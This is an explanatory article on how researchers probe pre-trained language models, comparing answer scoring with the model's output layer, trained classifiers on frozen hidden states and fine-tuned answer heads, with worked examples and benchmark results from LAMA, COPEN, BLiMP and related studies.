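# Probing pre-trained language models with answer scoring and trained classifiers

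## How a language model is probed: hidden states, output scores and added classifiers

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words. In pre-training, developers train it to predict words across a very large body of text. By the end, the network's internal numbers carry information about grammar, facts and the world that nobody entered by hand. Researchers probe a model to find out what that information is. They mostly either compare the probabilities that the model gives to candidate answers or train a small extra classifier on the numbers that it computes internally. The two methods often give different results for the same model, and each can mislead in its own way.

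### Inside the model

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the word after "so long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary that typically contains tens of thousands of them. A common word like "larger" is usually one token, while a rare one like "photoperiodism" may be split into several.

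The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component carries information from one token position to another, and a second component transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the new vector as the sum of the old vector, the attention output and the second component's output. The vector for a token at a particular layer is called a hidden state.

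GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 layers, each of which produces one hidden state per token. Each hidden state consists of 12,288 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 960 hidden states and nearly 12 million numbers. Anyone probing the model has to choose which hidden states to examine.

The output layer follows the last layer and turns the final hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In most next-token models it is a single matrix with one row of weights per token. To get the logit for "larger", the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the row for "larger" and adds up the products. The softmax function then converts logits to probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities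 are positive and add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 2 higher is about 7.4 times as probable. *RecycleGPT* (2023), a paper on a next-token model, describes this output layer as a "softmax-normalized linear classifier".

Models differ in which words they learn to predict. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a masked model, which learns to recover a random 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. Training replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a placeholder, [MASK], replaced 10% with random tokens and left 10% unchanged, so that the network would not depend on a placeholder that would be absent in later use. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters (the numbers that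 training adjusts, also called weights). *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept the architecture and the masked-word objective, dropped a side task of predicting whether two passages followed each other, and used over 160 gigabytes of training text, compared with 16 for BERT.

GPT and its successors are next-token models. Each position can use only the tokens to its left, and the model generates text by predicting a token, appending it and predicting again. These are the most common language models today, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, though much of the probing research was done on BERT and RoBERTa.

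A masked model can fill a gap in the middle of a sentence, but a next-token model would have to score the missing word before processing the rest of the sentence. For a next-token model, the researcher therefore rewords the sentence to put the answer last and takes the hidden state at the final token. Chat models have been trained further after pre-training to follow instructions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) excludes them and uses only base models, which have had no training beyond pre-training, on the grounds that instruction training shifts next-token probabilities in ways that would confound the comparison.

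### One sentence, three readouts

*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) uses the sentence "A cat is [MASK] than a mouse", with "larger" and "smaller" as the candidates. This simple example is used below to explain three readouts, which are ways of turning the model's internal state into an answer. All the numbers given for the example are invented.

In **answer scoring**, the researcher runs the sentence through the model and looks up the logits of the two candidate words at the masked position. If the logit for "larger" is 7.0 and the logit for "smaller" is 5.0, the margin is 2.0. Over the whole vocabulary the two words might have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.04, with much of the remainder going to "bigger" and "faster". To choose between the two candidates, the researcher applies softmax to their logits alone, which gives 0.88 and 0.12, so the answer is "larger". This is a zero-shot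 test because all the weights, including those in the output layer, come from pre-training rather than from training on the task. With a next-token model, the prompt could be "Compared with a mouse, a cat is", and the researcher would compare the scores of the two words as the next token. For candidates longer than one token, the researcher has to combine the probabilities of all their tokens and usually correct for length. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, call scoring by log-probability the standard zero-shot baseline for multiple-choice tasks.

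To train a **classifier probe**, the researcher collects sentences about many pairs of animals, labels each sentence "larger" or "smaller", runs them through the model and saves the hidden state at the masked position from a chosen layer. The model is then frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. Training adjusts only a new classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.

The simplest choice is a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "larger" if the total is above zero. To get a probability, the researcher passes the total through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

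p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b the constant. Suppose the hidden state for the cat sentence had just three numbers, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, and training had settled on weights of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8 with a constant of −0.5. The total is 0.5 − 0.4 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.2, and p is 0.77. Again the answer is "larger", but this time labelled examples set the weights that produced it. Current work on multiple choice uses the same formula. For *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), the researchers trained linear probes on 90% of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to predict from a hidden state whether an answer option was correct, and kept the other 10% for testing.

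A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a more flexible classifier. It computes one or more layers of intermediate values between input and output and applies a nonlinear function to them, so it can learn rules that a single weighted sum cannot express, such as "exactly one of these two numbers is positive". This helps if the model stores a property in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, but it also makes it easier for the classifier to compute the answer itself rather than read it from the model.

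Answer scoring and linear probing are closer relatives than they look. In a next-token model, the margin between "larger" and "smaller" is itself a weighted sum of the final hidden state, with the row for "larger" minus the row for "smaller" as its weights. So answer scoring is a linear classifier too, one whose weights pre-training happened to fix, and which works only at the end of the stack. A probe can have any weights and sit at any layer. (In BERT and RoBERTa the output layer has an intermediate layer of its own, so there the pre-trained readout is a small MLP.)

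An **answer-choice head** is a new layer that converts a hidden state into a single score for a possible answer. The researcher phrases the item as a question, "Is a cat larger or smaller than a mouse?", and runs the model twice, once with "larger" attached and once with "smaller". The head scores one hidden state from each run, usually that of a special marker at the start of the input in BERT-style models. Softmax converts the two scores into probabilities, and the higher probability gives the answer. Because the head starts from random weights, its scores are uninformative before training. It might give "larger" 0.03 and "smaller" −0.11, which softmax turns into 0.53 and 0.47, and another random start could reverse the order. After training on labelled questions, the scores might be 2.4 and −0.6, which softmax turns into 0.95 and 0.05.

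Fine-tuning, the usual method, trains the whole network along with the added classifier. Devlin and colleagues did this with BERT, adding a new classification layer and adjusting every weight in the network. After fine-tuning, the hidden states that the classifier reads are no longer the ones that pre-training produced.

| Readout | Weights that stay as pre-training left them | Weights that training on the task changes |
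|---|---|---|
| Answer scoring | All, including the output layer | None |
| Linear classifier probe on the larger BERT | All 340 million | 1,025 new ones (1,024 weights and a constant) |
| Answer-choice head with fine-tuning, same model | None | The new head and all 340 million |

Some methods combine frozen and trained weights. A researcher can freeze the layers and keep training the pre-trained output layer, as Talmor and colleagues do in part of their work, or freeze the whole model and train only a new answer-choice head, which amounts to a classifier probe applied to one candidate at a time. Readers therefore need to know which weights were trained, and the term "fine-tuned" alone doesn't specify this.

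### Reading the number at the end

How good 60% accuracy is for one of these readouts depends on the chance level and on how evenly the answers are spread. The chance level is the score of random guessing, which is 50% with two candidates and 20% with five. The majority baseline is the score of always giving the most common answer, and it can be well above chance. In a task by Talmor and colleagues with five options from "never" to "always", chance is 20% and the majority baseline is 35.5%. A classifier that scored 30% on this task would beat random guessing but do worse than always giving the most common answer.

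A trained classifier can also memorise its examples, so researchers test it on held-out data, which played no part in training. How they divide the data matters. If "cat, mouse" is in the training set and "cat, rat" is in the test set, the classifier may score well because it has learned that sentences about cats tend to go with "larger". For their size comparisons, Talmor and colleagues trained on animals and tested on general objects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), many hidden states come from a single chain of written-out reasoning and resemble one another. The researchers therefore split the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four, so that no probe was tested on a chain it had trained on. Choosing a layer is also a kind of training, since the best of 30 layers will look good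 partly by luck. *LUMOS* (2026) therefore chose the layer on one set of questions, the development set, and reported results on another.

Accuracy can be misleading when one label is rare. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict whether copying a hidden state from the reasoning into a run without reasoning will recover the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, copying recovers the right answer for 17% of the states on average, so a probe that always predicted failure would be about 83% accurate but useless. The researchers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in three of the four possible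 pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Giving every case the same score also gives 0.5, because ties count as half.

AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it can support a different conclusion from accuracy about the same scores. If a bias towards the word "larger" in a model's output layer raises every margin by 3 points, accuracy may fall to chance while AUC stays the same.

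### Two things in one score

If answer scoring gets 60% and a classifier probe gets 90% on a few hundred sentences like the one about the cat and the mouse, there are several possible explanations. The model may represent the sizes of animals, but the odd wording of the test sentence may keep this information from reaching the output. The output layer may favour one of the two words. Or the hidden states may only identify the animals, and the probe may have learned from its labels which ones are big. The scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, because each score measures a representation and a readout together. The notation in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reflects this by treating a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the data it trains on, the original model and that model's training data. Answer scoring has no trained probe, but its results depend similarly on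 the wording and the choice of candidates.

Researchers probe language models in four ways. Some train nothing and score answers with the model's own output layer, so that a success can be credited to pre-training. Others train classifiers on frozen hidden states, which may contain information that the output layer does not express in the requested words. A third group adds an answer-choice head and fine-tunes the model, which allows answers of any length and lets the model adapt to the task's format. A fourth group measures how many examples or bits a task requires, on the reasoning that the fewer it needs, the more the pre-trained model must already have supplied.

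These views differ on four questions. The first is whether the trained classifier reads information already in the representation or learns the task itself, which researchers try to settle with control tasks that have random labels. The second is how far the answer format alone can raise or lower a score. The third is whether hidden states hold answers that the output scores miss. The fourth is whether the model uses a property that a classifier can read from its hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats this last question as separate from the probe's accuracy, since a boundary that neatly divides the hidden states may play no part in producing the model's answer.

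## The case for scoring answers with the model's own output layer

Researchers who prefer answer scoring argue that its successes can be attributed to pre-training. If someone trains a classifier on 5,000 labelled sentences and it gets 90% of new ones right, some of that accuracy may come from the labelled sentences. Answer scoring involves no further training, so every weight behind the answer dates from pre-training, and a success must come from there too. Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, call this a major advantage of zero-shot tests.

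Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may store a fact and still miss it when the prompt is badly worded. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Obama is a __ by profession", an awkward prompt that may fail where "Obama worked as a __" succeeds. Supporters of answer scoring therefore treat the score as a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the model. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *COPEN*, pair it with an upper bound, the score after fine-tuning, which also includes whatever the model learns from the training examples.

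Some answers are right by chance, so the raw score is too high to use as a lower bound on what the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks uniformly at random among *K* candidates on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/K. With two candidates, 60% accuracy corresponds to having learned only 20% of the answers.

### Scoring a word or a phrase

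With K one-word candidates, whose logits at the blank are z₁ to z_K, the softmax from the cat-and-mouse example becomes:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A softmax restricted to the candidate answers keeps the ratio between their probabilities but discards the rest of the vocabulary, so it can overstate the model's confidence. If "larger" has a probability of 0.0003 and "smaller" 0.00004, the restricted softmax gives "larger" 0.88. Ranking the right answer against the whole vocabulary is a stricter test.

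Longer answers need one more step. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because such products quickly become tiny, researchers add logarithms instead. For a question q and an answer with tokens a₁ to a_n:

log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(a_n | q, a₁ … a_{n−1})

Every term is negative or zero, so an extra token can only lower the total, and long answers start at a disadvantage. The usual correction is length normalisation, which divides the sum by n to give an average per token. The correction can change the winner. Take the prompt "The largest animal on Earth is the", with three candidates and invented probabilities, and count each word as one token:

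| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| blue whale | 0.08, 0.90 | −2.63 | −1.32 |
| polar bear | 0.03, 0.95 | −3.56 | −1.78 |

"Elephant" has the highest sum and "blue whale" has the highest average. Normalising helps here, but it also puts "polar bear" above "elephant", even though the full phrase is less than a third as probable. Averaging favours phrases whose later words are highly predictable from the first. Neither rule is right in general, and a researcher's choice to report only one of them may decide the result.

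Lialin and colleagues tested next-token models on sentences with a blank in the middle by filling the blank with each candidate and comparing the summed log-probabilities of the full sentences. For example, they compared "A 41 year old is younger than a 42 year old" with the same sentence using "older".

### Facts and concepts

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They started from fact triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For most of the test, they wrote one sentence template per relation by hand and blanked out the object, as in "Dante was born in __". By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill the blank correctly. Each model ranked about 21,000 words that were in every tested model's vocabulary, and the main measure was how often the right word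 came first.

They allowed only single-token answers because longer ones would have required settings such as length normalisation, which they thought would obscure the knowledge they were trying to measure.

| Source of facts | Facts | BERT-large, right word first | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 5,527 | 10.5% | 7.6% (relation extractor) |
| T-REx (41 Wikidata relations) | 34,039 | 32.3% | 33.8% (relation extractor) |
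| ConceptNet (common sense) | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% (most frequent answer) |
| SQuAD (trivia questions) | 305 | 17.4% | 37.5% (trained question-answering system) |

The relation extractor was a program that collects facts from text. Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences known to state the facts and helped it match the names, so it was impressive in 2019 that BERT did about as well. BERT's result looks less impressive next to a system that always gives the most common answer for each relation, which would get 22.0% on T-REx. BERT-large did much better on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5%) than on many-to-many ones (24.3%). Across all of T-REx, its top ten answers included the right word about 60% of the time.

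Some of the failures show why Petroni and colleagues called these scores a lower bound. For Gordon Scholes's political party, BERT-large ranked "Labour" first and the expected "Labor" fifth, which counted as a miss. Petroni and colleagues defended using a single template by comparing the model to an ordinary database, which also returns nothing if a user asks for "is-working-for" when the relation is named "works-for". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes how later researchers raised BERT's LAMA scores by trying a more diverse set of prompts.

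Successes also need careful interpretation. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which names tend to appear together without understanding the sentences that state the facts. A correct answer still reflects something BERT learned in pre-training, but that may be simpler than the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

Peng and colleagues designed COPEN with this problem in mind. It has about 24,000 items in three tasks. In the first, the model gets an entity and has to pick the one most similar in kind from 21 candidates. For Inter Milan the answer is Pohang Steelers, another football club, although "Milan" appears far more often alongside Inter Milan. The researchers used an older set of word vectors to filter out items that could be solved from word co-occurrence alone. The second task asks whether a statement about a concept is true, as in "Mammals raise their young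 on milk". The third asks for the concept that fits an entity in context. If Dolly is running on the grassland, the right concept is "animal", since nothing in the sentence shows that Dolly is a horse or even a mammal.

These are the accuracies for the smaller version of BERT, in percent:

| Task | Chance | Answer scoring | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar entity | 4.8 | 20.3 | 16.1 | 27.3 | 79.5 |
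| True or false property | 50.0 | 49.4 | 61.6 | 68.1 | 91.4 |
| Concept in context | 27.7 | 37.6 | 34.3 | 49.5 | 85.6 |

On two of the three tasks, answer scoring, which needs no training, beat the trained probe. Peng and colleagues suggest this happened because the training and test items covered different concepts, so a probe that had learned shallow patterns from the first set could not use them on the second. On the third task, judging statements true or false, answer scoring performed at chance and the probe scored more than 11 points higher. Either the hidden states held information that the output layer did not express, or the probe learned part of the task from its labels.

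COPEN also shows how much results can depend on which text is scored. In the similarity task, the researchers could score the whole filled-in sentence, only the candidate's name or only the original entity's name. BERT got 11.3%, 7.5% and 20.3% respectively. They tried the options in preliminary runs and reported the best, so some choices were made with the answers in view. With 3,909 test items, though, lucky selection can't explain a gap this large. A reader who saw only the 7.5% result would have set the lower bound far too low.

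Overlapping words had an even larger effect. BERT scored 68.9% on 688 items that Peng and colleagues had excluded because the entity and the answer shared a word, such as "University" in Stanford University and University of California.

*Life after BERT* applied zero-shot scoring more widely, to 29 models from eight families with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Lialin and colleagues used the tasks from *oLMpics* and some small sets of sentences from psychology experiments. On age comparison ("A 41 year old is __ than a 42 year old"), RoBERTa-large got 98.6%. The largest version of T5, a Google model that learns to restore missing stretches of text, got 100%. BERT-large got 50.6%, the same as always giving the more common answer. Larger GPT-2 models did not always do better. The version with 0.8 billion parameters got 69.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion got 51.9%.

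No model did well on a task that lists people of three different ages and asks whether the first, second or third is the oldest. The best score was 37.8%, against a majority baseline of 34.0%, yet after fine-tuning most models were perfect or nearly so. Lialin and colleagues concluded that existing pre-training methods cannot teach such tasks, though they also point out that a model can have the necessary information and fail because of the wording. The scores are therefore only a lower bound on what the models learned in pre-training, and they don't support so strong a conclusion.

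In their own results on one of the psychology sets, adding a full stop to the sentences raised the share for which the smaller BERT put the expected word in its top five from 3% to 52.9%. The set has fewer than 100 items, but a full stop doesn't give a model common sense. The effect was milder on the *oLMpics* tasks, where adding a full stop changed accuracy by more than 10 points in 6% of model-task combinations.

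Some answers marked wrong were also good English. In a sentence where Rosaline announces "Checkmate" and is getting really good at something, many models answered "this" or "it" and got no credit, because the expected answer was "chess". The researchers judged 79.4% of the largest T5's predictions plausible, while its official score was 58.8%.

### Scoring whole sentences

Answer scoring can also test grammar, where the candidates are complete sentences. A next-token model scores a sentence with the same sum of log-probabilities as before. A masked model has no such sum, since it predicts each word from both sides. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, proposed a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood:

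PLL(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens of W)

The researcher makes one copy of the sentence per token, masks a different token in each copy, and runs the model on each copy to get the log-probability of the original token. The sum of these log-probabilities can be used to rank sentences, but it isn't the log-probability of the sentence, because the model predicts each token from all the others.

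Masking one token at a time can make rare words look far more predictable than they are. If the vocabulary splits "photoperiodism" into "photo", "period" and "ism", the model can guess a masked "photo" from the other two pieces. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) fixed this by also masking the later pieces of the same word. This worked better than both the original method and masking the whole word, and the choice of method changed results even on carefully matched sentences.

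Such matched sentences, called minimal pairs, differ in one feature that makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge". The model passes if it scores the grammatical sentence higher. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), which takes probability-based scoring beyond grammar, traces the systematic use of the method to Marvin and Linzen in 2018. Neural networks of that time did poorly on their pairs. BLiMP, a 2020 benchmark, expanded the method to 67,000 pairs in 67 sets. Using pseudo-log-likelihoods, Salazar and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa beat GPT-2 on BLiMP by up to 3.9 points overall. The lead was about 10 points on some phenomena, including the rules for words like "ever" that need a negative context.

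An old objection is that probability and grammaticality are different things. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a very improbable sentence when he wrote it, and it is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a simple model of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message m and expresses it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0), so the probability of a string s is

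P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. Suppose that errors have a small probability ε and that K different errors are equally likely. If we ignore other messages that might have produced the same string, the correct sentence has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and the version with one particular error about P(m)(1 − ε)ε/K. Dividing one by the other cancels P(m) and leaves K/ε. With ε at 0.01 and K at 20, the good sentence is 2,000 times as probable as the bad one, however strange the message is. Chomsky's sentence should therefore still beat its own scrambled version.

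The same reasoning explains why sentences with different messages make bad comparisons. One message can easily be 10,000 times rarer than another, which would outweigh the factor of 2,000. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. On the English sets, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B scored the right sentence higher in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences and tried to separate good from bad by score alone, the AUC never exceeded 0.75. Length normalisation helped a little, as did a related score that also subtracts each word's overall log-frequency so that rare words don't lower a sentence's score.

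Critics such as Leivada and colleagues see this as a real difference from people, who can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts this poor separation. The reply seems right, but it also means that raw probability can't reliably label a single sentence. Researchers who want such labels have trained probes on hidden states instead, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* reports that adding the sentence's log-probability to such a probe did not consistently improve it.

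### Why the pre-training objective matters

A low zero-shot score can also reflect a mismatch between the test and the model's pre-training task. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, examined this by training models from scratch on the same text. Some models learned to predict the next token, while others learned span corruption, a masked objective in which the model generates short stretches that have been removed from the text. The models had 4.8 or 11 billion parameters, and the researchers tested three architectures with each kind of objective.

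After 84 billion tokens of training, models trained to continue text averaged between 39.6% and 42.4% on a collection of about 30 tasks where chance was about 33%. Masked models, which were trained with span corruption, averaged between 34.6% and 37.8%. Wang and colleagues judged masked models unsuitable for prompted zero-shot tests and left them out of the later ones. The prompts require a model to continue a text, which next-token models are pre-trained to do and masked models are not. The wording probably also widened the gap, since many of the prompts came from the GPT-3 team, who had tuned them by hand for their own next-token models. On a second collection with more varied prompts, even the next-token models stayed close to chance.

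Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of other tasks, and the order reversed. The masked encoder-decoder, which has one stack of layers for reading the input and another for writing the output, now gave the best results. Its zero-shot score, the lowest of all at 84 billion tokens, had been a poor guide to how useful its pre-training would be.

These findings do not undermine the LAMA or BLiMP results for BERT. Wang and colleagues did not test BERT-style models, and both benchmarks had BERT fill in masked words, which it was trained to do. The studies suggest that answer scoring gives a useful lower bound when the question resembles the pre-training task, and that comparing two models is unfair when only one was trained on the format being tested.

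### Asking the model whether an answer is right

The methods described so far need a list of candidate answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used output probabilities to judge answers that the model had written itself. The model first answers a question freely. A new prompt then repeats the question, presents that text as a proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops just before the choice. The researcher reads the probability of "(A)" from the output layer. This probability, called P(True), requires no additional training.

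The researchers tested this on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, filling in missing last words, school mathematics and programming problems. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) typically stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated, meaning that its values did not match how often the answers were right.

Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, clearly on short answers and less on long ones such as programs. If four of the five attempts disagree with the proposed answer, that is useful evidence against it. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

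Worked examples don't change the weights, so success still mostly reflects pre-training, but the test is no longer zero-shot and the examples may teach the format. Hu and colleagues object to asking models whether a sentence is grammatical, because a network that had never seen the word "grammatical" could have learned all the grammar and still fail the question. The same objection applies to P(True), since a model may have learned a fact but be unable to use the word "True" in the way the prompt requires.

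Kadavath and colleagues also tried a trained alternative called P(IK), for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They added a new output head and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. When trained only on trivia, P(IK) separated known from unknown trivia questions with an AUC of 0.86, but its AUC on the missing-last-word task was only 0.61. Adding that task and others to the training data raised the second figure to 0.85. A supporter of answer scoring would say that the original problem recurs here, because much of the 0.85 came from the extra training.

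P(True) is still in use. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), it detected a model's own wrong answers with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.84 across eight settings, better than a probe on the hidden states. When the study instead asked the models to write their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.59, even though it told them to use the full range and avoid round numbers. The written numbers took only 3 to 19 distinct values, compared with 440 to 1,330 for P(True), so they lost most of the gradation in the output probabilities.

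## The case for training a classifier on frozen hidden states

Answer scoring works only when some word or sentence can stand for the answer, and many properties that researchers study have no such word or sentence. In "love is blind", the word "love" is a noun, but writers almost never point this out, so pre-training does little to make the output layer assign a high probability to the word "noun". Asking the model for the part of speech is open to the same objection as asking it whether a sentence is grammatical.

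The output layer is also limited because it uses only the last hidden state, where information from the middle layers may have faded. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) compared classifiers trained mainly on the top layer of BERT or the first GPT with classifiers trained on a weighted mixture of all layers. The mixture scored 1 to 3 points higher on average, and they attributed this to the most relevant information being in the middle layers. Earlier work had suggested that top layers may specialise too heavily in predicting the next word. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists what classifiers have since recovered from hidden states beyond next-word predictions, including syntax trees and the correct answers to questions the model got wrong.

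Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. A year later, another group applied it to a neural translation system. Unlike older systems, this one had no grammar built in, and the group wanted to know how much grammar it had learned.

### Training a part-of-speech probe

Part-of-speech tagging is the standard example. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used 17 tags and the smaller version of RoBERTa, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. The general procedure is as follows:

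1. Take sentences in which people have tagged every word, run them through the frozen model, and save each word's hidden state at every layer. If the vocabulary splits a word into several tokens, average their hidden states, as Hewitt and colleagues did, or keep only the last one.
2. For one layer, fit p = softmax(Ah + b), where h is the hidden state, A has one row of weights per tag and b has one constant per tag. With 17 tags that makes 17 × 768 + 17 = 13,073 numbers to train. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p(correct tag). A probability of 0.5 for the correct tag costs 1 bit, and 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. To allow nonlinear rules, replace the formula with an MLP.
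3. Repeat this for the other layers and choose one on development data.
4. Test the chosen probe on new sentences and compare it with a baseline, such as the same probe trained on the model's input embeddings. These are the vectors that the model looks up for each token before any layer adds context.

The third step needs care. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's code would be correct before the model had written any. It split the data 50 times and chose the layer each time without using the test data. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits, and neighbouring layers did about equally well, so it would have been too precise to claim that the property sits "at layer 30".

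### Edge probing

A single word's hidden state is enough for tagging, but much of grammar concerns relations between words. Tenney and colleagues designed edge probing to cover both. Each item consists of a sentence, one or two marked spans of words, and a label. In "Mary pushed John", the spans might be "pushed" and "Mary", and the label would identify Mary as the one who pushed.

The language model stays frozen. A small trained layer condenses the vectors inside each span into one fixed-length vector, and a two-layer MLP turns the result into a separate yes-or-no probability for each possible label. The classifier receives only the hidden states inside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come through them.

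These are some of the F1 scores for the larger BERT. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier found.

| Task | Input embeddings only | Mixture of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Who did what to whom | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
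| Properties of participants, such as awareness | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Pronouns that need common sense to resolve | 53.0 | 61.4 |

A part-of-speech score of 96.9 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A classifier given only the word scores 88.1, so context adds 8.8 points. Context adds more for grammatical relations and less for the last two tasks, which depend more on meaning. Tenney and colleagues concluded that these models encode syntax better than semantics, though the uncertainty on the pronoun task was about 6 points either way.

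They ran further checks on ELMo, an older recurrent network. With random weights above the embeddings, ELMo still beat the embeddings alone, so some of its gain comes from the network's structure. Pre-training accounted for over 70% of the full gain. They also gave the embeddings-only classifier one neighbouring word on each side, which closed 72% of the gap to the full model, so most of the useful context was very close by, but not all of it. ELMo's score on grammatical relations was only 7 points lower for words eight tokens apart than for adjacent words, while the scores of the classifiers with local context fell quickly with distance.

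### How large should the classifier be?

Tenney and colleagues kept their MLP small to limit its expressive power. Others allow only linear classifiers. A linear classifier can use only information that is already represented simply, so its success shows that the information is easy to extract. Belinkov quotes Hupkes and colleagues, who worry that a more complex probe may infer features that the network itself doesn't use.

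Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation holds about a property, they reasoned, then the quantity to estimate is mutual information. Let T be a word's tag and R its hidden state. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before anyone looks at the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

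I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities of the tags. But a probe's expected cross-entropy on new data equals H(T | R) plus a penalty for the mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of the tags, H(T), at 3.61 bits, and their best probe on a multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The hidden states therefore contain at least roughly 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would have given a lower bound of 3.11 bits, which is also valid but further from the true value. Researchers should therefore use the best-performing probe they can find, however large. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs of random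 sizes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. A large probe that only memorised its training examples would do badly on new ones, so it would lower the estimate rather than inflate it.

Their definition has an awkward consequence. According to the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no computation on a sentence S can add information about T:

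I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

Now assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same hidden states. Then some function can turn the hidden states back into the sentence. That function is also a computation, so the inequality applies again:

I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

Both can hold only if the two quantities are equal, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain sentence does.

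The assumption that different sentences produce different hidden states is mild, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves it for next-token models, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof. BERT is a masked model, so the assumption remains only plausible for it.

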